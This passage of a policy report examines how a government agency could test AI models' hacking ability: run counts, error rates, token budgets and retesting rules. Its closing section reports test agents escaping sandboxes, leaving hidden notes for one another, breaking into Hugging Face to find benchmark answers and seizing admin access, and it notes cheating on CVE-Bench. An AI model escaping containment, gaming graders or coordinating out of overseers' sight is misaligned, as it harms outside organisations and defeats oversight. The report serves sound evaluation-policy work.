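Even if the NSA's secret tasks are realistic and free of faults, a model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. The agency therefore has to decide how many times to run each task before it places a model above or below the threshold. When a model rarely succeeds, testers need far more runs than they usually carry out.

### Why the same model succeeds once and fails the next time

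A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text. It gives every possible next token a probability and picks one partly at random. Testers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but results vary even at temperature zero, partly because of tiny rounding differences in the computers running the model. An agent's surroundings add more variation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists tool errors, time limits and delays in other software among the causes.

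Small differences between runs grow as an agent works. One copy of a model might begin by guessing a password while another reads a configuration file, and twenty commands later the two are attacking different machines. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured the effect on 500 software-repair tasks. It tested every combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text. The gap between a combination's best and worst overall scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One model's scores at temperature zero ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

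An attacker can use an unreliable model, because one success may be enough. Let *p* be the chance of success in one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of failing *k* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success.

The attacker would need 100 attempts on average to succeed once. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost of $168 per run for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated network of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). At that price, one success would cost $16,800 on average, which is cheap for a gang hoping for a $1 million ransom.

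Real attempts are not always independent. A failed attack on a bank's network may set off an alarm and ruin the next one. But an attacker can search a program's source code for flaws on private computers, where failures cost only money. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD were searches of this kind.

The formula applies to a single task and gives wrong answers for an average over many. Bjarnason and colleagues tested an agent that solved 34.4% of the tasks on a first attempt. If it had had that same chance on every task, it would have solved 88% of them at least once in five attempts. It actually solved 52.9%, because it was nearly certain to solve some tasks and very unlikely to solve others. It solved only 15.5% of the tasks on all five attempts.

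### What a series of failures can rule out

Testers can't observe the true success rate *p* directly, so they estimate it with *p̂*, the share of *n* runs that succeeded. They express their uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range produced by a method that would capture *p* in 95% of repeated experiments. The usual formula is *p̂* ± 1.96√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*).

This formula doesn't work when a model fails every time. The estimate *p̂* is then zero and the interval has no width, as if 20 failures had proved that the model could never succeed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against the formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends a Bayesian method or the Wilson interval, which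 is more reliable in small samples.

If a model succeeds on each run with probability *p*, the chance that it fails 20 times in a row is (1 − *p*)^20, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 14%. Twenty straight failures are therefore still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a model that succeeds one time in seven. As a rule of thumb, the highest success rate compatible with *n* straight failures is about 3/*n*.

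Testers need 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from a model that succeeds at a task 1% of the time, since 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. At $168 a run, that is about $50,000 for a single task. The actual cost could be higher, because the $168 figure comes from runs that all succeeded, and a failing run often continues until it has used up its budget.

Testers usually use far fewer runs. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* averages results over five runs on each narrow task and ten on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with a 32-step attack. A model that can solve a task one time in ten will fail all five runs 59% of the time. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of its ten attempts, which gives a Wilson interval of 11% to 60% for its true success rate. Had it failed all ten, that rate could still have been as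 high as 26%.

Small samples also make it hard to rank models. GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's expert tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A few weeks earlier, AISI had reported 73% for Mythos Preview on expert tasks, though possibly on a different set. Mythos Preview would have been above a 70% threshold in the earlier result and below it in the later one.

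Consistent success costs much less to establish. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. Those runs cost about $2,000 and put the true success rate at 78% or more with 95% confidence. That calculation accounts for chance but not for flaws in the test. A setup error had given the model more access to the network's internal systems than AISI intended, and more runs would have repeated the error.

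### Why 40 tasks can count as 13

Testers can also gather evidence by adding tasks, but related tasks add less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. A model that understands one flaw in a file server will probably do well on four similar ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlation between scores within each group of related tasks. If every group has *m* tasks and the scores within a group have correlation ρ, the variance of the average score is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times what it would be if all the scores were independent.

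Suppose a benchmark has 40 tasks, five on each of eight programs, and ρ is 0.5. The factor is 3, so the 40 tasks carry as much information as 13 independent ones. A score of 50% then has a margin of about 27 points either way, compared with 15 under the usual formula.

Miller found a gap of this kind in real data from DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Its clustered standard error was just over three times the ordinary one, so the test was only about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. The 41 flaws in ExploitBench are all in one browser's JavaScript engine, so a high score may be a poor guide to attacks on a hospital's file server, even if it is a good guide to attacks on Chrome.

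Repeating the same tasks helps only up to a point. In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly across tasks, from 0 to 100%. Running each task four times halves the variance of the average score compared with running it once. Even unlimited runs would remove only two-thirds of the variance, because the rest comes from which tasks the testers chose.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* introduces AI 800-3, a February 2026 report that distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions, and it has a wider uncertainty interval. When NIST tried its methods on 22 models and three public benchmarks, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

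Generalized accuracy fits the June order better than accuracy on a fixed list of puzzles, because the order concerns a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". NIST estimates generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models, which treat each question's difficulty as a random draw from a larger population. These models resemble the examination method that CAISI used to compare DeepSeek with American models. They give narrower intervals than simple averages do, provided their extra assumptions hold.

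Part of the variation comes from models answering the same question inconsistently. The same models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, but their answers to any one question were less consistent in the logic set than in the set about tables. In a hacking test, such inconsistency would be a warning, because an attacker can exploit it by trying again.

A companion draft, AI 800-2, covers how to choose, run and report automated benchmarks. It draws on CAISI's experience of testing models with American companies, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July an international network of government testers, whose ten members include the United States and Britain, built on the draft in NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network advises testers to run each item several times, report their uncertainty,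 and calculate in advance how many items they need to detect a difference of a given size. This advice is mainly for tests simpler than those of hacking agents, though the network expects many of the practices to apply to those too. NIST's practices are voluntary, and the NSA has not disclosed whether it follows them.

### How budget and effort move a score

The calculations so far assume that each run gives the model a fair chance. AISI and the security firm Irregular tested this assumption in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* by giving models much larger token budgets than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount.

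AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If each doubling of the token budget adds the same amount, about 5.4 percentage points, the model passes a 20% threshold at roughly 14 million tokens. Testers would place it below the threshold if they stopped at 10 million tokens and above it if they stopped at 20 million. The threshold therefore has to specify a budget as well as a success rate. METR (2026) reaches the same conclusion for any task on which extra spending brings large gains.

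When token budgets are small, agents fail the hardest tasks first. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the tokens an agent needed rose with the time the task would take a skilled person. No model finished The Last Ones, about 20 hours' work for an expert, with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated that the longest task the best models could complete 80% of the time was about two hours long with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours long with 50 million.

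This can make a series of failures misleading. Suppose a tester has 300 million tokens and spends them on 30 attempts of 10 million each at a task that needs 30 million. All 30 fail, and the rule of thumb puts the true success rate below 10%. Ten attempts of 30 million tokens each would have used the same number of tokens and might all have succeeded.

If a score is still rising when the test stops, it is only a lower bound on the model's ability. Mythos Preview was still making progress at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. On a healthcare benchmark, however, AISI found that every model's score levelled off within the usual token budget, probably because it is easier for an agent to check whether an exploit works than whether medical advice is right.

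Weak elicitation lowers scores in other ways too. AISI reviewed 6,390 records of test runs for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* and found problems including refusals and faulty tool use.

Testers can also overstate a model's ability if they adjust prompts and tools until it does well on certain tasks, then report its score on those same tasks. NAAIMES suggests, as a rough guide, using 70–80% of the items for tuning and keeping the rest for the final score. With 40 secret tasks, that leaves eight to 12 for the final score. A model that solved five out of ten would have a Wilson interval from 24% to 76%, too wide to show whether it had passed most thresholds. The NSA could avoid much of this loss of precision by tuning on public tasks and saving the secret ones for the final test.

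### Two ways to get a designation wrong

The NSA makes a false designation if it rates a model above the threshold when the model's true ability is below it, and a missed designation if it rates a dangerous model below the threshold.

A false designation could delay the developer by up to 30 days, plus however long the trusted partners have the model to themselves. It also keeps a useful tool from defenders who are not partners and takes up testers' time.

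If a model with strong hacking abilities is not designated, it goes on sale before banks and hospitals have had time to patch their systems. The developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model later, but that will not undo a break-in or recover stolen data.

Officials can calculate both error rates before testing begins. Suppose they want to flag any model that completes a certain network attack in at least 10% of attempts, but not one that completes it in 1% or fewer. The table compares four rules they could adopt, again assuming each run costs $168.

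| Runs | Successes needed to designate | Chance of missing a model with a true rate of 10% | Chance of designating a model with a true rate of 1% | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 12% | 18% | $3,360 |
| 30 | 1 | 4% | 26% | $5,040 |
| 50 | 2 | 3% | 9% | $8,400 |
| 100 | 4 | 1% | 2% | $16,800 |

Going from 20 runs to 30 without changing the rule flags more dangerous models but also more harmless ones. To reduce both errors, officials have to require more successes as they add runs. Even the 100-run rule gives no clear answer for models between dangerous and harmless. It would designate a model with a true rate of 3% about a third of the time.

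False designations can outnumber correct ones when few models are dangerous. If four of 40 models have a 10% chance of success on each run and the rest have a 1% chance, the 30-run rule would probably designate all four, but also about nine of the other 36.

The table's figures also hold only if every success is genuine. On CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, models succeeded by cheating in 4.8% of runs. At that rate, a model with no real ability would collect four or more false successes in 100 runs about 71% of the time, which is enough for designation under even the most careful rule in the table. Someone therefore has to read the record of every successful run.

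Officials must also decide how to treat a model when its test results are inconclusive. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI increased its testing of safeguards because early results meant it could not rule out "Critical", its highest cyber level. That level includes models that can carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal. Under a similarly cautious rule, the NSA would designate a model unless the upper end of its interval was below the threshold. With a 10% threshold, a model would have to fail 29 times in a row to avoid designation.

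The opposite rule designates a model only if the lower end of the interval is above the threshold. With a 10% threshold, Mythos Preview's three successes in ten would lead to designation under the Wilson interval, which starts at 11%, but not under another standard method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which starts at 7%. Bowyer and colleagues generally prefer Wilson because Clopper–Pearson intervals tend to be too wide. The NSA should choose between them before it sees the results.

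The order sets no error rates, but officials could publish acceptable ones without revealing any test tasks. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) points to export rules, which for decades have set public limits for encryption and computer hardware while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

### What a review of 30 days can establish

The order's 30-day limit does not apply to the earlier step of deciding whether a model is covered. But if companies submit models close to release, as officials reportedly prefer, both steps may have to fit into about a month.

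GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, so one copy of the network could host 46 runs in 30 days. If all 46 failed, the true success rate could still be about 6%. Testers would need seven copies running in parallel to complete 299 runs in the same period. GPT-6 Astra, the previous model, took 42.6 hours per run, and each run cost $429. With that model, 299 runs would need 19 copies and cost about $128,000.

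These sums are manageable for one task but not for a whole benchmark. Running 40 tasks at $50,000 each would cost $2 million per model, so CAISI's entire 2026 budget of about $15 million would cover seven models. Developers could supply some of the computing power, as Anthropic has promised to do.

Shorter tests are much cheaper. AISI's narrow tasks cost about $10 a run on average, even with 50 million tokens, so 299 runs would cost around $3,000. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a leaderboard whose 21,730 agent runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. Cost also depends on the model. According to The Decoder, a 100-million-token run on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Attackers pay the same prices, so a cheap model with a low success rate may be more dangerous than its score suggests.

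Testers can save time by varying the number of runs per task. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, mostly outside hacking, it cut the planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the scores. The tool needs more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, so it will probably save the fewest runs on tasks where success is rare but attackers could exploit it. Even so, the NSA could begin with a few runs of every task, drop the tasks that a model always solves, and spend the rest of the month on those it solves occasionally or never.

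A month is enough to confirm that a model is very capable. The 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would have taken about eight days on a single copy of the network. A month is also enough to rule out frequent success on a modest number of tasks, with a given scaffold and budget.

The pre-release testing period is not long enough to establish that a model cannot do something. After release, attackers have many months to improve their scaffolds while the price of tokens falls. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI expects the two Astra models to be more capable than its published results show. If the NSA finds that a model is below the threshold, it should record how many runs it made, how many tokens each run had, and how high the model's true success rate could still be given the failures.

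## How long a verdict lasts when models keep changing

The NSA's verdict on a model applies to one version, tested with a particular scaffold, budget and set of safeguards. After the test, the developer may retrain the model, customers may connect it to better tools, and the price of running it may fall. Any of these changes could allow an attack that was too difficult for the model, or too expensive, during the test.

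### What can change after a test

The most direct change is to the model's weights. Developers save successive copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and the one they release may be later than the one the testers saw. This happened with Mythos Preview. The checkpoint that AISI first tested completed The Last Ones, its 32-step attack on a company network, in three of ten attempts. It never completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. A newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

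With only ten attempts each, chance alone could explain either gain. But *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared results from about 15 hacking benchmarks and also found the later version much stronger. The early version was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the later one was roughly seven months ahead of the trend. Anthropic gave the later version to its Project Glasswing partners, so AISI's first published verdict was about a weaker model than the one the partners were using.

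Developers can also fine-tune a finished model, or train it further on a narrower kind of work. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-5.6 Sol to make GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is better at finding zero-days and chaining exploits and refuses fewer risky requests. OpenAI offers GPT-5.6-Cyber only for authorised security work. If a model's weights are public, anyone can fine-tune it for any purpose.

The other changes do not alter the model's weights. A better scaffold can stop an agent from losing track of a long attack, and a larger token budget gives it time to recover from mistakes. Customers can make both changes without telling the developer.

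Changes to safeguards affect who can use an ability the model already has. On OpenAI's set of hacking jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk. If OpenAI loosened that rule, some customers would gain access to abilities that testers had already measured. A price cut would similarly widen access for attackers with little money.

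### The British ranges from April to December

AISI's range results are the best public record of how quickly such verdicts go out of date, because the institute has tested successive models on the same networks. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines across four sections of a network. An attacker must work through a planted sequence of vulnerabilities, taking 32 steps to get from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to complete all 32 in any attempt. AISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access. The Decoder reported that by July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 were close to completing the full attack on average, with Sol slightly ahead.

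Cooling Tower was supposed to test attacks on industrial equipment, but the first Mythos checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to get through first. Its failure therefore revealed little about whether it could attack that equipment.

AISI built a later range, Zero Energy, to be much harder. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research and has separate systems of user accounts for its offices, network managers and researchers. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, the company signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and security software watches each machine. The security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Nobody deliberately planted a route for an attacker to follow. According to Help Net Security, the model started on an attacker's computer with a connection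 to the network but no password, and had to obtain the scrambled form of the research administrator's password. On Windows networks, an attacker can often log in with the scrambled form itself.

The table shows how many attempts succeeded on these three ranges.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | None | Not reported |
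| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | None | Not reported |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Best average progress in July | Not reported | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not reported | Not reported | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Not reported | Not reported | 12 of 12 |

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the lower figure for GPT-5.5, and AISI's later report gives the higher one. The difference of one success in ten is well within the noise between runs.

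The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time the institute used it. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget. The success rate no longer distinguishes the two Astra models, since both are at 100%, but the newer model's median cost per run was $168, about 60% below its predecessor's.

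The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched the safeguards off, and no human or AI defenders responded to alarms. The testers had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well on the simulated machines. A fault in the router let the models pose as computers inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Mathur reported that the next version will have separate tests for attackers starting outside and inside the network. For now, the 23 successes are strong evidence of what the Astra models can do from inside a hardened network, but much weaker evidence of whether they can break into one.

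The results also show that a verdict can become outdated without any change to the model. In September, the security firm Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but had not successfully attacked "fully hardened" ones (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). By 1 December, AISI had watched the model take over a hardened network in every completed run. The two organisations used different targets, and Irregular's may have been harder. But officials who had relied on the September test to reassure a company with a network like Zero Energy's would have been wrong.

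AISI has also tried to estimate how fast models are improving by measuring the longest tasks, in human expert time, that they can complete at least 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would make the tasks nearly six times longer after a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend as well. The estimates for the best models are uncertain because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. For models released over the past year, the trend is also about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million.

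### When an expensive attack becomes cheap

Suppose the NSA finds that a model can break into a certain kind of bank network, but only at a cost of $100,000 in tokens per success. Officials might decide that few criminals would pay that much, but they would then need to know how long the price will stay high.

*The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI (Roodman, 2026), estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, the $100,000 attack would cost about $28,000 after six months and $10,000 after 11. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a slower fall for leading models, of fivefold to tenfold a year. At the fivefold rate, the cost of the attack would fall to $10,000 after about 17 months.

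Officials should not rely heavily on either forecast. Roodman used five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill, none of which involves hacking. Unlike a science exam whose questions stay the same every year, a bank can install patches, replace old machines and hire people to watch its network. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* also notes that Epoch concedes developers may tune their models for particular tests without improving them as much at real work.

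The fall in cost is uneven too. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a hard science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for about four hundredths of a cent, according to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. That is a 750-fold fall. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, it would have been less than 50-fold. On other tests, costs stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly. The overall fall also slowed over two years from 66% a quarter to 32%, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor*. The slower rate is slightly less than fivefold a year, so the 13-fold average may already be too high to use in a forecast.

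The little evidence from hacking tests also shows costs falling, but by widely varying amounts. UK AISI compared pairs of models on tasks that both could always solve. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, a 45-fold fall. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12, a 2.5-fold fall. Both comparisons use the developers' advertised prices.

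Most of these savings come from new models. The 13-fold figure compares the cheapest model that can reach a given score at each date, so it does not mean that a model the NSA tested in January will be 13 times cheaper a year later. A bank's risk can therefore grow even if the January verdict remains correct for the model tested. A cheaper new model may get its own review if it is closed and American, but the August framework reportedly leaves out models that have public weights or no longer count as state of the art. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open models with hacking abilities like Astra's to become available during 2027.

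The NSA could keep a verdict current by recording the tokens used and dollars spent on each success, and stating the price at which it would change the verdict. It could then check market prices every few months, which would cost far less than testing the model again.

### What counts as a new model

The order gives the NSA director's determination no expiry date and does not define what counts as a new model. Product names are a poor guide to whether the model has changed. AISI tested two different sets of weights under the name Mythos Preview, while Mythos 5 and Fable 5 shared an underlying model. Testing once per product name would have missed the second set of Mythos Preview weights and covered the shared model twice.

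A rule based on computing power is easier to apply, because developers know how much they used. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one if the modification took more than a third of the original's training computation. That may be a sensible way to decide who is responsible for documentation, but it would miss every improvement to a scaffold and probably most fine-tuning for hacking, which can require far less computation than training a model from scratch.

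The security industry has dealt with changing products for decades. Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems, and more than 30 countries recognise its certificates. The NSA runs the American branch. The manufacturer writes a security target, which specifies the product's version and settings, the threats it is supposed to resist and the assumptions about its surroundings. An accredited laboratory tests the product against that document, and a national body issues a certificate that covers only the version and settings tested.

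A manufacturer that changes a certified product can submit an impact analysis listing each change and its effect on security. If the national body agrees that the changes are minor, it extends the certificate to the new version without a full evaluation. A major change requires a re-evaluation, though the laboratory can reuse earlier results for the parts that stayed the same. Several minor changes can add up to a major one. The scheme also allows reassessment of an unchanged product, because attackers may have invented new methods since the first test. Certificates normally expire after five years.

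Officials could borrow much of this for AI. A verdict could identify the exact weights by a digital fingerprint and list the scaffold, tools, budget and safeguards used in the test. The developer would then report changes to any listed item, and officials could compare them with the record. A verdict would also expire on a set date, though five years would be far too long for models whose hacking ability improves within months.

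The impact analysis would be harder to adapt for AI models. If a firewall's maker changes 200 lines of code, an engineer can trace which functions use them and argue that the password checks are unaffected. Fine-tuning can alter billions of numbers in a model at once, and nobody can tell from reading those changes whether the model has become better at attacking file servers. The direction of the change can also be surprising, since AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, even as average scores rose. A developer could therefore describe its changes but would have to run tests to learn their effect.

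Common Criteria also has a well-known problem with urgent repairs. If a manufacturer fixes a dangerous flaw the week after certification, customers may have to choose between the certified version and the safer one until the fix is certified. An AI scheme could create the same problem with safeguards. When somebody finds a jailbreak, the developer should be able to block it the same day and have the new safeguard tested later.

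### Four rules for retesting

Officials could retest at every release, when a model crosses a threshold of ability or training computation, on a fixed schedule, or continuously through standing access. The table shows when retesting under each rule would detect the changes described above, and it lists the two kinds of threshold separately.

| Change after the test | Every release | Ability trigger | Computation trigger | Every six months | Standing access |
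|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later checkpoint, same name | Only if it counts as a release | If a short test detects it | Only after much more training | At the next test | Soon |
| Fine-tuned version | At release | If a short test detects it | Rarely | At the next test | Soon, if the developer shares it |
| Better scaffold or larger budget | At the next release | If the short test uses it | Never | At the next test | Soon |
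| Weaker safeguards | At the next release | Only if tests include safeguards | Never | If tests include safeguards | Soon |
| Lower price | At the next release | Never | Never | If testers record costs | Soon |

**Testing every release** is the easiest rule to understand and leaves the developer little room to argue that a change was too small to matter. But at the pace before the order, six models in three months, a $2 million test of each would cost the government $48 million a year, more than three times CAISI's 2026 budget. The rule would also encourage developers to save up improvements for a few large releases, or to avoid calling an update a release.

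Testers could save money by giving each new version a short test, and a full one only if its score rises by more than a set amount. AISI's full suite of narrow tasks has 96 items, so running each five times at about $10 a run would cost less than $5,000. But the short test has to include tasks that the old version failed. Mythos Preview already solves the longest tasks in the suite every time, so a much stronger successor could score the same on them.

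A trigger based on training computation requires no testing, and the developer can predict months ahead when a model will reach it. President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Such a threshold works best as a backstop because it does not account for the extra ability a finished model gains when it is allowed to work for longer.

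Retesting on a fixed schedule catches improvements that come from outside the developer, such as a better public scaffold. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 combined a schedule with a trigger. It required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computation, a measure that also counts more efficient training, or after six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and better elicitation methods. Six months looks long today, because at AISI's February estimate, the tasks that leading models can complete would become about 2.4 times longer in that time. But shorter intervals would waste testers' time on old models that hardly anyone still uses.

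Testers with standing access can examine a new checkpoint as soon as it exists and try a new attack method the day it is published. After its first report on Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint, tested it and corrected the public account within weeks. In the United States, the access described in the June order ends when the model goes to trusted partners. However, the agreements CAISI's predecessor signed in 2024 also covered models after public release, so the centre could do the later tests without a new order.

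Standing access requires a permanent staff and secure computers, and it gives thieves more time to steal an unreleased model. It may also show the government how customers use the product, if testers can see the developer's records of misuse. Those records would help testers learn whether real attackers had found methods the tests missed, but customers have reason to object to the NSA reading them.

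Under every rule, the government can reduce the burden of retesting, because a success doesn't need to be rechecked each time the scaffold improves. Once a model has broken into a network, testers know that those weights can do it. The danger may decline if companies repair the flaws it used, but the model will keep the ability. A failure is always provisional, since a better scaffold or a larger budget might have led to a success, so retesting should concentrate on models just below the threshold. A developer whose model is above the threshold could ask for a new test when it thinks the threshold is outdated.

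On that basis, the most practical approach would combine a short test of every new set of weights, a full test when the short-test score rises sharply, and a scheduled review about every three months of models that are near the threshold and still in wide use. Three months is a judgement based on the current rate of progress, and officials should lengthen the interval if progress slows. A model fine-tuned specifically for hacking should get a full test regardless of its score, as GPT-5.6-Cyber would have under this rule.

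### Rating the model or the whole system

Officials could rate the bare weights or the complete product, including its safeguards, tools, usage limits and rules about who may have an account. Common Criteria certifies a product in a stated operating environment, and the same approach has advantages for AI. If officials had rated only the weights, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 would have received the same rating despite their different safeguards and customers. Ratings of the complete products would reflect those differences. Developers could also improve their ratings by strengthening their safeguards, which would not affect a rating of the weights alone.

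The case against relying on system ratings is that safeguards can fail suddenly. One new jailbreak can make a rating worthless, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the safeguards. System ratings make even less sense for open models, because the developer can't control how people run them. AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but that asking again got past the refusals.

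AI systems also far outnumber models. A single model may power a chat service, a coding agent and hundreds of products from other companies, each with different tools. The government could not test them all, but it could test the model once with safeguards off, ask developers to group their products by shared tools and safeguards, and then test the most permissive product in each group.

The government would use the bare-model rating to judge how carefully the developer must guard the weights and how bad a theft would be. That rating would last as long as the weights did, though it could be revised upward. The system rating would help determine who can safely have access, and it would need frequent checks, some of which could be automatic. OpenAI already tests Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing, and a government tester could require the same check after every change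 to the safeguards.

With separate ratings, officials might have responded more narrowly to the Fable 5 jailbreak in June. Amazon's report concerned the safeguards on the public product, so officials could have suspended Fable 5's system rating while Anthropic built and tested a new classifier. The jailbreak alone would have given them no reason to take Mythos 5 away from the partners using it to repair software. If they also suspected that someone in China had obtained Mythos, they would have had to cite that suspicion to justify restricting it.

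## Whether autonomous agents can be tested safely

To measure what a model can do without safeguards, testers switch them off, tell the model to break into a system and give it the tools to try. If they have sealed the test network properly, the model can attack only simulated targets. If they have left a connection open, or the agent finds a way out, they have launched a real cyberattack with a model whose abilities they do not yet know. This happened in 2026 in tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI.

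### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a piece of software to retrieve a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access, but they could install software packages through an internal service that was connected to the internet. In July 2026 agents used previously unknown flaws in this service to get online and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, although GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part.

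OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated" when it disclosed the incident on 21 July. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), published five weeks later, shows that the isolation had been failing since May. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in the package service, and on 26 May an agent got online through it. An internal team noticed some of this at the time. On 4 July heavy traffic from the agents crashed the service and the security team rebuilt it, but the leaders handling the outage did not know that agents had been using it to exchange messages. OpenAI resumed the tests, and by 8 July agents were online again.

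Over the following days, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and login credentials. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off three days later, after the agents had turned back to the company's internal network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

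The difficulty of the tasks was a large part of the cause. They included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most agents had already found the correct flag by cheating, but some had read the benchmark's paper and code online and concluded that the grading software would also check how they had found it. Many agents went on attacking Hugging Face, which did not raise their scores because OpenAI's version of the software made no such check.

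OpenAI also had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it had not run them on these tests. It estimates, with hindsight, that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its past tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which a model might have reached the internet. In six runs, models broke into the systems of three outside organisations. All six used a test environment from the security firm Irregular. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left it enabled.

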